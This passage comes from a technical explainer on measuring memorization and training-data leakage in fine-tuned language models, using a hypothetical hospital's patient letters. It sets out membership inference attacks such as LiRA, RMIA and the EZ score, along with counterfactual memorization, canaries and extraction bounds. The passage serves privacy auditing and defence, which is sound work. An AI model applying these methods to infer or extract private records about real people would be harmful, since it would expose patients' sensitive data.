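The method assumes that the trained letters would have changed by the same amount as the held-out letters if the model had not been trained on them. This is called the parallel-trends assumption. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) puts it in terms of the difference between the two groups, which would be the same afterwards as before without the treatment. In the example, the trained letters start 5 hits ahead, and the method assumes they would still be 5 hits ahead if the hospital had trained on other letters instead.

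Nobody can check this directly, but random selection makes it plausible. It would be much less plausible if the hospital trained on letters from before 2010 and held out later ones, because names, doctors and letter formats change over time.

The estimate of memorization also depends on whether learning the style adds a fixed number of hits or multiplies them. Hits on the held-out letters rose by 35, a factor of 2.4. If learning the style multiplies hits, the trained letters would have reached 72 without memorization, which leaves 18 for memorization instead of 25. The closer the two groups' initial hit counts are, the less this choice matters.

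When a name appears in both groups, the subtraction can remove real memorization. If a surgeon signs letters in both, for example, the model can memorize the surgeon's name from the trained letters and score hits on the held-out ones. The hospital should therefore split its data by patient rather than by letter, and score doctors' names separately.

Szep and colleagues held out 10 percent of their letters as a test set. Running the attack on those letters before and after fine-tuning would have helped show whether the higher probabilities of the true names came from memorization or from the model adapting to the department's letters in general.

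### Which records changed

The model can get different names right before and after fine-tuning even if the totals are similar, so the evaluator should list the gains and losses name by name. Each gain is a possible leak, and the evaluator needs the counts of both gains and losses to calculate the uncertainty. Suppose the 60 extra hits on trained letters in the example come from 70 gains and 10 losses, and the 35 on held-out letters from 45 gains and 10 losses. If the letters are independent, the estimate of 25 memorized names has a 95 percent range of roughly 3 to 47, so it is quite rough even with 2,000 names.

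The double difference also doesn't show which of the gains are memorized. Lesci and colleagues state that the method supports claims about the average effect on a group, not about a single record. If Mr Lindner's name is among the 70 gains, the hospital has grounds to investigate his letter but hasn't yet shown that the letter caused the hit.

A record's risk also depends on what else is in the training data. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, every canary appeared four times, and the right code typically ranked about 970th of 10,000. When they included other canaries more often, codes that still appeared four times typically ranked first. A hospital that finds Mr Lindner's letter safe after one round of fine-tuning would need to test it again after adding more letters.

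### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

The base model can also be used before fine-tuning starts to identify which records are most at risk. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned three small base models on six kinds of text, using a million short passages at a time. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They then trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run to predict which passages the models would memorize in later runs.

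The classifier uses three kinds of features. The first is how much a standard compression program shrinks the passage. The second is how predictable the passage is to the base model, both on average and from token to token. The third is how easily the base model learns the passage. To measure this, the researchers take a single training step on that passage alone, see how much the model's prediction error falls, and then undo the step. They also measure the size of the passage's gradient with respect to the model's weights.

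For the Pythia model, compressibility was a weak predictor of memorization, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.78 across the six kinds of text (random ranking gives 0.5). The AUC was between 0.87 and 0.995 for predictability, between 0.82 and 0.999 for ease of learning, and between 0.90 and 0.999 for all the features together.

A more practical test measures how much memorization an evaluator would find by inspecting only the riskiest 1 percent of passages. The table shows the share of Pythia's memorized passages this would catch, using new text from the same source.

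| Text | Ranked by predictability alone | Ranked by all features |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 89% | 95% |
| Old books | 96% | 98% |
| Mathematics pages | 39% | 74% |
| Computer code | 28% | 33% |
| Chatbot conversations | 7% | 7% |

The figure for conversations is low partly because Pythia memorized about 4 percent of them, so even a perfect ranking could fit only about a quarter of the memorized ones into the top 1 percent. Memorization of web pages, by contrast, is so rare that fewer than 1 percent of the flagged passages were memorized. An evaluator would have to read about 10,000 flagged passages to find 90 memorized ones.

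Predictability alone does nearly as well as the full classifier on web pages and books, which suggests that much of what the models memorized was close to what they would have written anyway. The examples Borkar and colleagues print are mostly boilerplate, such as cookie notices, legal disclaimers and standard blocks of code. The memorized passages also shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than similar unmemorized passages did. If a cookie notice appears on hundreds of pages, the model would probably complete it correctly for a page it had never seen. A test on held-out passages would show how many of these "memorized" passages depend on the model having trained on a particular record.

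The predictions are still useful for deciding what to remove. When the researchers removed the riskiest 10 percent of the computer code and fine-tuned a Qwen model again, its memorization rate fell from 3.72 to 1.87 percent. Removing a random 10 percent lowered it only to 3.65 percent. On the mathematics pages, the rate fell from 0.86 to 0.01 percent. The models' general abilities hardly changed.

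A classifier trained on one model family also worked fairly well on the others, with an average AUC of 0.92, so a hospital might be able to use an existing classifier without first fine-tuning a model on its own letters. However, the researchers tested exact 50-token passages and no medical text, so the same features may not identify the letters whose surnames would leak.

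## Reference models and tests of membership

An evaluator who already has a copy of Mr Lindner's letter can test whether it was in the training data without getting the model to write anything. The evaluator runs the letter through the model and decides based on the probability of each token. This is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tried it on hospital discharge records, among other data. Membership in such a dataset can itself be sensitive. If a clinic that treats only HIV fine-tunes a model on its letters, anyone who can show that a patient's letter was among them learns that the patient has HIV.

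### Dividing by a reference model's probability

The simplest test uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, usually averaged over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests membership. However, Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* that short and simple texts get high probabilities, and so low losses, whether or not a model trained on them. A test based on loss alone therefore flags simple non-members and misses complicated members.

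To correct for this, the evaluator needs a reference model, which is a second model that did not train on the text. The evaluator computes the text's probability under the model in question (the target model), then under the reference model, and divides:

$$\text{ratio}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

Take two invented sentences of twelve tokens each. Only the one about bees was in the fine-tuning data.

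| Sentence | Target model | Reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wound is clean and dry and the patient feels well. | 10⁻⁴·⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| He hopes to be back with his bees in early June. | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻³⁰ | 1,000,000 |

The sentence about the wound has a raw probability more than 10¹⁹ times that of the sentence about bees. The bee sentence has the higher ratio, because its probability is much higher under the target model than under the reference model. The wound sentence still has a ratio of 16, since fine-tuning on discharge letters makes every sentence of this kind more probable. The evaluator therefore needs a threshold, and sets it by computing the ratio for known non-members and picking a value that only, say, 1 percent of them exceed.

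When the reference is the base model, the logarithm of the ratio is the change in log probability from before fine-tuning to after. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, used this version on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a threshold that allowed a false positive rate of 10 percent. When they fine-tuned all the weights on Wikipedia text, the test flagged 19.2 percent of the training texts, about twice what random flagging would catch. It flagged 81.6 percent when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

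### Many reference models

One reference model gives a single estimate of how predictable a text is to a model that never trained on it. It doesn't show how much that estimate varies between training runs, or how much training on the text would change it. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper where they argued for low false positive rates, estimates both.

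The evaluator takes a pool of texts and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so about half of the models have trained on any given text. For each text, the evaluator collects the losses of the models that trained on it and fits a normal distribution to them, then does the same for the models that did not. If the target model's loss on the text is $s$, the score is the height of the first curve at $s$ divided by the height of the second:

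$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

Suppose the models trained on the sentence about bees have an average loss of 2.1 per token on it and the others have 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.0, the score is about 20, which is fairly good evidence of membership. For the sentence about the wound, the averages might be 0.49 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A target loss of 0.40 is much lower than 2.0, but it gives a score of only about 1.5 because training on this sentence would barely have changed the loss.

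Training dozens of language models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. One version of LiRA uses only models that were not trained on the text and measures how unusual the target model's loss would be among theirs. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) can work with one or two reference models. It computes the same ratio for the text and for many other texts, then scores the text by how many of them have a lower ratio. SPV-MIA fine-tunes a single reference model on text generated by the target model. If the target is a fine-tuned model, its base model can serve as the reference, which requires no training.

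How well a membership test works depends heavily on the reference model. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compares two reference models, the base model and one fine-tuned on held-out text from the same dataset. For a small Llama model fine-tuned on news articles, the test identified 27.0 percent of members with the base model as reference and 41.2 percent with the fine-tuned reference, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. This makes sense because a reference model that has learned the style of the articles cancels out more of what the target learned in general. But on a set of medical instructions, the test identified 8.2 percent with the base model and 14.2 percent with the fine-tuned reference, while the plain loss, which uses no reference model, identified 25.6 percent. Dividing by a reference model usually helps, but an evaluator should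 check that it does.

### Why researchers report results at a very low false positive rate

Two hypothetical tests are each applied to 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Test A flags 550 members and 450 non-members. Test B flags 100 members and one non-member. Both are right about 55 percent of the time, but a letter flagged by test A is only slightly more likely than not to have been in the training data, while a letter flagged by test B was almost certainly in it. For the 100 patients whose letters test B correctly flagged, only test B's result amounts to a privacy breach.

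Overall accuracy and AUC do not show this difference, which is another reason to report results at a low false positive rate, usually 1 or 0.1 percent. Measuring such a rate takes many non-members. With 1,000, a rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to a single false positive, so choosing slightly different non-members could double the rate or reduce it to zero.

### LiRA on pretrained models

Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Breadcrumbs* that membership tests on large language models have often done only marginally better than guessing. The tests might have been too weak, or the models might have held little to detect. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran LiRA at a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with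 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models.

LiRA worked, but not very well. When the researchers trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across six model sizes (guessing gives 0.5). In a preliminary test, doubling the number of reference models from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2 percent, so adding more would not have helped much.

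Repeated passes over the same text made membership easier to detect. The AUC was 0.620 for a model trained once on a full dataset and 0.744 for a model of the same design trained twice on half the data. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, so it is closer to the repeated-pass cases than to ordinary pretraining.

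Hayes and colleagues also measured how stable the verdict on a single text was. They trained 127 target models on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts, and ran LiRA on each with the same reference models. The AUC stayed at 0.752 plus or minus 0.007, but many individual verdicts changed from model to model. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, the verdicts on 18.4 percent of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that LiRA flagged the text in roughly 41 to 59 percent of the models.

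A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 15 percent of the correct detections were on coin-flip texts. About another 27 percent were on texts that were less evenly split, but where at least 28 percent of the models still gave the minority verdict. One reason may be that models partly forget texts they saw early in training, which would make the verdict depend on where a text fell in the training order.

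A hospital could therefore trust LiRA's estimate of how detectable its letters are on average, but should be much more careful with a verdict on Mr Lindner's letter. The hospital will release only one model, and if that model reveals his membership, it doesn't matter to him that a model from another training run might not have. But the evaluator cannot tell from one model whether a positive verdict is due to his letter or to chance variation in the training run.

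A positive result also doesn't mean that the model would ever write the letter. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA detected most easily and found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily they could extract it.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models have proved much easier to test, but simply comparing them with the base model is noisy. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 synthetic educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on held-out texts of the same kind, so about 84 percent of the improvement on the training texts did not depend on membership.

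The remaining gap of 0.062 is easily obscured, because words that are common throughout the dataset can show very large drops in loss in members and non-members alike. One token whose loss falls by 10 raises the average drop over a 100-token passage by 0.1, which is more than the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore slide a window of a few tokens along the text and count the windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower total loss, ignoring how much lower it is. They repeat this with several window sizes and average the results. Over eleven datasets, this method identified 14.6 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the strongest earlier test.

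Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, went further by looking only at the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong, meaning those where its top guess is not the actual token. A training step raises the probability of the actual token with a force proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability. If $p$ is already 0.95, little can change. If $p$ is 0.05, training on the text gives a strong push that may still leave another token on top. The score is

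$$\text{EZ}(x) = \frac{\text{total rise in log probability at the wrong guesses}}{\text{total fall in log probability at the wrong guesses}}$$

with both totals measured against the base model. If the rises add up to 6 and the falls to 2, the score is 3. The researchers tested it on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members per dataset. The table gives the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights, but for Llama 2 they used LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

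| Text and model | Plain loss | Ratio to base model | SPV-MIA | EZ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 | 4.1% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| News articles (XSum), GPT-2 | 5.5% | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% |
| Short news (AG News), Llama 2 | 1.6% | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

An evaluator who had used the plain ratio on the first model would have concluded that it revealed very little.

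The method of fine-tuning also made a large difference. On the XSum articles, the EZ score caught 99.0 percent of members when the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama 2's weights and 17.6 percent when they used LoRA. For GPT-2, the figures were 82.6 and 1.5 percent. This may be partly because the LoRA models learned less from the articles overall. When Mireshghallah and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that predicted new text about equally well, their test caught 19.2 percent of members after full fine-tuning and 15 to 17 percent after training only small added modules, a method similar to LoRA. But their test was much weaker than the EZ score, so it could have missed a real difference.

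The EZ score tends to mistake short, hard-to-predict texts for members. In one experiment, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members in general, and the base model did unusually badly on them. A short discharge note full of the department's own abbreviations might fit this description. The base model would predict it poorly, but the fine-tuned model would have learned the abbreviations from other notes, so the note would look like a member even if the hospital had held it out.

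### Telling members from non-members without the model

These experiments used members and non-members of the same kind. When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers have often collected the two groups separately, for example by using old Wikipedia pages as members and pages written after the model's training as non-members. A test can then appear to work just because the groups differ in date or topic.

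In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) checked eight published test sets by trying to separate members from non-members without querying any model. For one set, they looked for the latest date mentioned in each text. For others, they trained a classifier on which words a text contains, or searched for rare words that appear mostly in members. The table shows the share of members correctly identified in four of the sets, at a false positive rate of 5 percent for the Wikipedia pages and 1 percent for the rest.

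| Test set | Best published test, using the model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages, before 2017 or after 2022 | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, any earlier date or March 2023 | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, February or March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In the third row, the baseline classified a paper as a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. Even a gap of one month produced differences in wording. The papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the terms "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and the submission deadline for the ICCV conference was in the same month.

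The comparison is slightly unfair to the published tests, because the word classifiers were trained on labeled examples of members and non-members, which most membership tests don't use. Some of the margins are also tiny. On a set of book excerpts, the blind classifier beat the best published test with an AUC of 0.914 to 0.880, but its AUC fell to 0.803 when Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both its training and test data. The test sets are still flawed, because a blind baseline should do no better than guessing, and 0.803 is far above that. The published tests may have detected some real membership, but we can't tell from their scores on these sets.

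An evaluator can run the same check on any split. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* includes a word classifier as a control, and it identified 0.2 to 1.4 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate, about what guessing would give. If a hospital's word classifier does much better than that, the trained and held-out letters differ in some way unrelated to the model, and the hospital should redraw the split before running any membership test.

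### Whether a membership test can prove training

Zhang and colleagues argue that better test sets would not be enough for an author or patient who wants to prove that a company trained on a particular text. The accuser has to show that the test rarely flags the text when a model has not trained on it. For a text $x$, that rate is

$$\text{FPR}(x) = \Pr\big[\text{the test flags } x \text{ in a model trained without } x\big]$$

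where the probability is over repeated training runs. The accuser has only one model and can't run the developer's training again. Accusers therefore usually measure something else, namely how often the test flags other texts in that one model. The two rates can differ completely. Suppose that models trained without Mr Lindner's letter happen to give it a low loss half the time, but never give a low loss to any other letter outside their training data. The measured false positive rate would be zero, and the chance of a false accusation about his letter would be one half.

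The accuser might instead compare the text with others that could equally have been in its place, but these are hard to find. Later texts differ in date, the problem that blind baselines expose. Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but they can only support a claim about the last few weeks of data, and the developer may have collected that source a year earlier.

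Another proposal is to compare a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could have picked Leo Osborne, and a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the rest of the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan fiction about Harry Potter. Publication changed the other training texts, so the draft is not a fair comparison even if the author chose between the versions at random.

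Membership tests also often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine an auditor who accuses a company in court and is discredited when the company shows how often the test is wrong on such records. If Mr Lindner returned to the hospital a year later, his second letter might repeat most of the first. A test might then flag the first letter because the model was trained on the second. That would still be a leak of his data, but it would not prove that the first letter was in the training set.

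Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. For the first, an author plants a random code, called a canary, in the text and checks how the model ranks it among the codes the author could have chosen. If the true code ranks in the top 10 of 10,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 0.1 percent. For the second, an author watermarks the text before publishing it, using a secret key to favor certain words slightly, and later tests the model for traces of that key. Both methods need preparation, so neither helps with a letter that a hospital has already used.

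The third is extraction. If the accuser tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts and about $|\mathcal{U}|$ outputs would have been equally plausible, then the chance of getting the exact text by accident is at most roughly

$$\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

This chance is negligible for a long, unusual passage because there are so many plausible alternatives, but it is not negligible for a surname. With 1,000 prompts and 5,000 plausible surnames, the bound is 20 percent, and the real chance is higher for a common name because surnames are not equally likely.

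The argument seems right for outsiders who want to accuse the developer of a large commercial model. It is much weaker for a hospital that fine-tuned its own model, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for any setting in which the evaluator controls the training. The hospital can fine-tune new models without Mr Lindner's letter, using different random seeds, and count how often the test still flags the letter. But even if the test flags it in none of 20 such models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 models.

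## Models trained with and without a record

Besides testing for membership, a hospital that can fine-tune many models can measure how much training on Mr Lindner's letter changes what the models write. The other baselines only approximate this.

The definition comes from work on classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photo. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how far a training algorithm $A$ memorizes the label $y_i$ of example $i$ in a dataset $S$:

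$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. Training involves chance, so each probability is a share of training runs. Suppose a photo of a cat has the label "dog". If 95 percent of the models trained with that photo call it a dog, and 5 percent of the models trained without it do, the score is 0.90. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

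Feldman also argued that an accurate model has to memorize some of its data. If only one letter in the hospital's data describes a rare disease, there is no way to determine from that letter whether more such patients will come or whether it is a fluke. A model that fits none of these one-off cases will therefore also fail on the ones that recur. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 categories, where the frequency of each category is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17 percent of the examples would be the only one of their kind, and a model that did not fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

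*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) took up the question of how to test this theory on real data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* then adapted the definition to text:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

This is the effect of training on $x$, averaged over models trained on random subsets $S$ of the data. Performance $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ for which the model's top guess is correct, given the true text before each token.

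Training a separate pair of models for every record would be hopeless with millions of records, and the difference between two single runs would be mostly noise. The researchers instead reused one set of models for every record, as LiRA does. Here is an invented example with four models and two letters:

| Model | Trained on letter A? | Accuracy on A | Trained on letter B? | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
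| 1 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes | 0.70 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.84 | No | 0.69 |
| 3 | No | 0.62 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 4 | No | 0.58 | No | 0.71 |

For letter A, the averages are 0.82 and 0.60, which gives a score of 0.22. For letter B, they are 0.71 and 0.70, a score of 0.01.

The comparison needs at least two models. *TRAP* points out that a pair trained in the same way on complementary halves of a dataset gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. The estimate for any one record is noisy, so a hospital with two models could learn how much its letters matter on average but very little about Mr Lindner's.

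### Scores on news articles and web pages

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* reports results for three datasets of about 2.1 million documents each. The researchers trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. These are some of the scores for news articles:

| Text | Score |
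|---|---|
| An announcement printed entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| A soup recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| A report about a suspended student in Texas | 0.28 |
| A templated notice about new stock options | 0.04 |

Feldman showed that the average memorization score should equal the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The news models got 47.6 percent of tokens right in their training articles and 31.1 percent in new ones, so the average score for their articles should be about 0.165. The report about the student scored well above that, although it looks like ordinary news. The models made 60 passes over their data, far more than is usual in pretraining, and the scores rose with the number of passes.

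A record can have a low score for two reasons. Models predict a stock notice well whether or not they trained on it, because the same website publishes hundreds like it. Some badly formatted or foreign-language texts also score low, because models predict them poorly even after training on them. An evaluator should therefore report the average for models trained with the record and the average for models trained without it, as well as the difference.

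A third problem is that the score barely reflects memorized private details in templated text. The web data included pages that named a person and their high school and said the person had not yet joined the site. These pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Almost every word on them is standard, so even a perfectly memorized name would hardly change the average. In a 150-token letter, always predicting a three-token surname instead of never predicting it adds only 0.02 to the score. A hospital should compute the score on the surname tokens alone.

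### Differential privacy as a limit on the score

Differential privacy limits the same difference before training starts. In its strictest form, adding one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number the hospital chooses. Suppose the model completes the prompt with "Lindner" in 0.2 percent of training runs without Mr Lindner's letter. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it does so in at most 0.54 percent of runs with the letter. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit is about 30 percent, which is little protection.

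This limit applies to every record, including the most exposed one, whereas counterfactual memorization is an average measured afterwards. If Feldman is right that models need to memorize one-off cases, preventing memorization should lower accuracy, mostly on rare cases. Feldman cites image classifiers that were 82.7 percent accurate on a set of house-number images with differential privacy and 92.8 percent accurate without it.

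### Text with many copies

Suppose a patient's phone number appears in 40 of the hospital's letters, and the fine-tuned model gives the number to anyone who asks. If the hospital removes one letter and trains again, the model still learns the number from the other 39. So each letter's score is close to zero, even though the letters together caused the leak.

The news data show the same effect. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* treats this as an advantage because the aim was to filter out common phrases and public knowledge. That is reasonable for a standard notice, but a phone number that a hospital has copied into 40 letters could also score low while still being private.

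Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how misleading the score can be. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each with its true answer and four near-copies with one token replaced. The table gives the average fall in loss on a record when it is in the training data, and how closely the model's answer matched the record's answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

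| Records | Fall in loss due to the record itself | Match between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-copies | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The records with near-copies were about five times as extractable by this measure, but their memorization score was only about a third as high.

Meeus and colleagues suggest measuring how much each training record affects the prediction of a given text. The largest effect was on average 9.1 times the second largest for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for a record with near-copies. A ratio near 1 is a sign that the record's own score is too low. The same check on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, found near-duplicates that the researchers had not planted. For letters, though, searching the text for copies would take much less computation.

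Once the hospital knows about the copies, it should remove them as a group. It has to compare a model trained on all the letters with one trained on none of the 40 to find out whether its letters caused the model to reveal the phone number. If it wants to know what Mr Lindner's data contributed, it has to remove everything about him, including later letters and any letter about his wife that mentions him. Removing exact copies may not be enough, because *Hubble* reports that models trained on reworded versions of a biography still revealed the personal details in it. For dangerous knowledge, the group to remove may be a whole topic, which is why some developers filter such material out before pretraining.

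The many-model method needs the same change. If each of the 40 letters has an independent one-half chance of being in a model's training subset, the chance that a model is trained on none of them is about one in a trillion. The hospital therefore has to include or withhold all 40 together for each model.

### A stricter comparison

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over the data, and the result also depends on how many the models have completed when they are compared. During the first passes, the loss on a held-out letter falls as the model learns the department's style. Later it rises as the model overfits to its training letters. Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with and without the letter after the same number of passes, so part of the score can come from the model that never saw the letter getting worse at predicting it.

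*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* proposes a measure called contextual memorization, which uses the lowest loss that the model without the text reached at any point in training:

$$\text{mem}_{\text{ctx}}(x,e) = \frac{\min_{e'} L_{\text{without}}(x,e') - L_{\text{with}}(x,e)}{\min_{e'} L_{\text{without}}(x,e')}$$

Here $L(x,e)$ is the loss on text $x$ after $e$ passes, and a negative result counts as zero. The paper's version of the counterfactual score has the same form but uses $L_{\text{without}}(x,e)$ in place of the minimum. With invented losses, the two compare as follows:

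| Passes | Loss without the letter | Loss with the letter | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The contextual score is never the higher of the two, because the lowest loss is never above the current loss. The researchers explain the idea with the example of an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have predicted much of the paragraph anyway, so needs less memorization to recite it.

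In one experiment, researchers compared measures of memorization by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on strings from an artificial language whose grammar they knew. Three of the strings appeared at different frequencies. Under a fixed loss threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures both reversed that order. The comparison models had trained on no copies of these strings, but they could predict the more frequent ones better because those shared more grammar rules with the rest of the data.

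For a privacy question, the ordinary counterfactual score seems more appropriate. If the hospital had left out Mr Lindner's letter, it would still have released a model from one point in training, which might not have been the point at which the model best predicted his letter. The researchers link the counterfactual measure to privacy and their own measure to the study of learning. The two scores should be close anyway if the hospital stops training when the loss on held-out letters is lowest.

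Contextual memorization also requires retraining without each text. To avoid this, the researchers substituted the lowest loss on a test string with the same frequency. That worked well in an artificial language, but it is harder to judge whether two hospital letters are equally easy to learn.

### A substitute that needs no retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models*, propose a test that uses only the model under study. They split a training text into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$. They then divide the probability of the suffix after its true prefix by its average probability after $c$ random prefixes $q_i$ from the training data:

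$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

Suppose the model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.02 after "The murder was committed by" and 0.001 on average after random prefixes, a ratio of 20. If it gives "Lindner" a probability of 0.18 after the opening of his letter and 0.00001 on average after random prefixes, the ratio is 18,000. Tiwari and colleagues count a text as memorized if the suffix is probable enough after its true prefix and the ratio is above a threshold.

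To check the ratio against counterfactual memorization, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text, then retrained them without each of 50 prefix-suffix pairs in turn. The suffixes were names that appeared in the data between one and about 500 times. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, but with only 50 pairs, the 95 percent range is roughly 0.54 to 0.83. The researchers also chose names across the whole range of frequencies, and frequency affects both measures, so the correlation might well be weaker among rare names, which matter most for privacy.

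They then applied the test to larger models, from the OPT and Llama families, using text from their training data. In the largest models, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that a simple probability threshold would label as memorized failed the new test. The share was highest for short names, many of which belonged to places or well-known politicians. Even in a set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, about 40 percent failed.

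These figures suggest that raw extraction counts include a lot of common text, but they don't show that 55 to 90 percent of the sequences would have appeared if the model hadn't been trained on them. The ratio only measures whether a suffix is common in general, so a suffix that can be worked out from the prefix can still get a high ratio. The answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" is very improbable after a random prefix, so it would get a huge ratio even if the model did the arithmetic. So would "Lindner" after a sentence that mentions his wife by her surname. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the evaluator has ruled out clues in the prompt.

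The opposite error is also possible. If fine-tuning made a model produce one patient's name after almost any prompt, the ratio would be near 1 and the name would be wrongly classed as common. But the test handles the copied phone number better than the single-record score does, because the number stays improbable after unrelated text no matter how many letters contain it.

Another weakness is the threshold, which Tiwari and colleagues set for each model at the average ratio for a set of easily predicted phrases. This does not guarantee any particular false positive rate. They also warn that the method may give biased results for models with later training, such as instruction tuning, because it is unclear which text the random prefixes should come from. They recommend using the ratio to rank texts, not to replace the counterfactual score.

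### Planting records at random

Anyone who controls the training data can also avoid retraining by planting canaries, which are random sequences inserted to test whether the model memorizes them. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this method and used it to test Smart Compose, a Google system trained on billions of sequences.

The evaluator ranks a canary's random code among all the codes it could have had. The unused codes serve as the baseline, so no second model is necessary. The rank then gives the exposure of the true code:

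$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 n - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible codes.

| Rank of the true code among 10,000 | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.01% |

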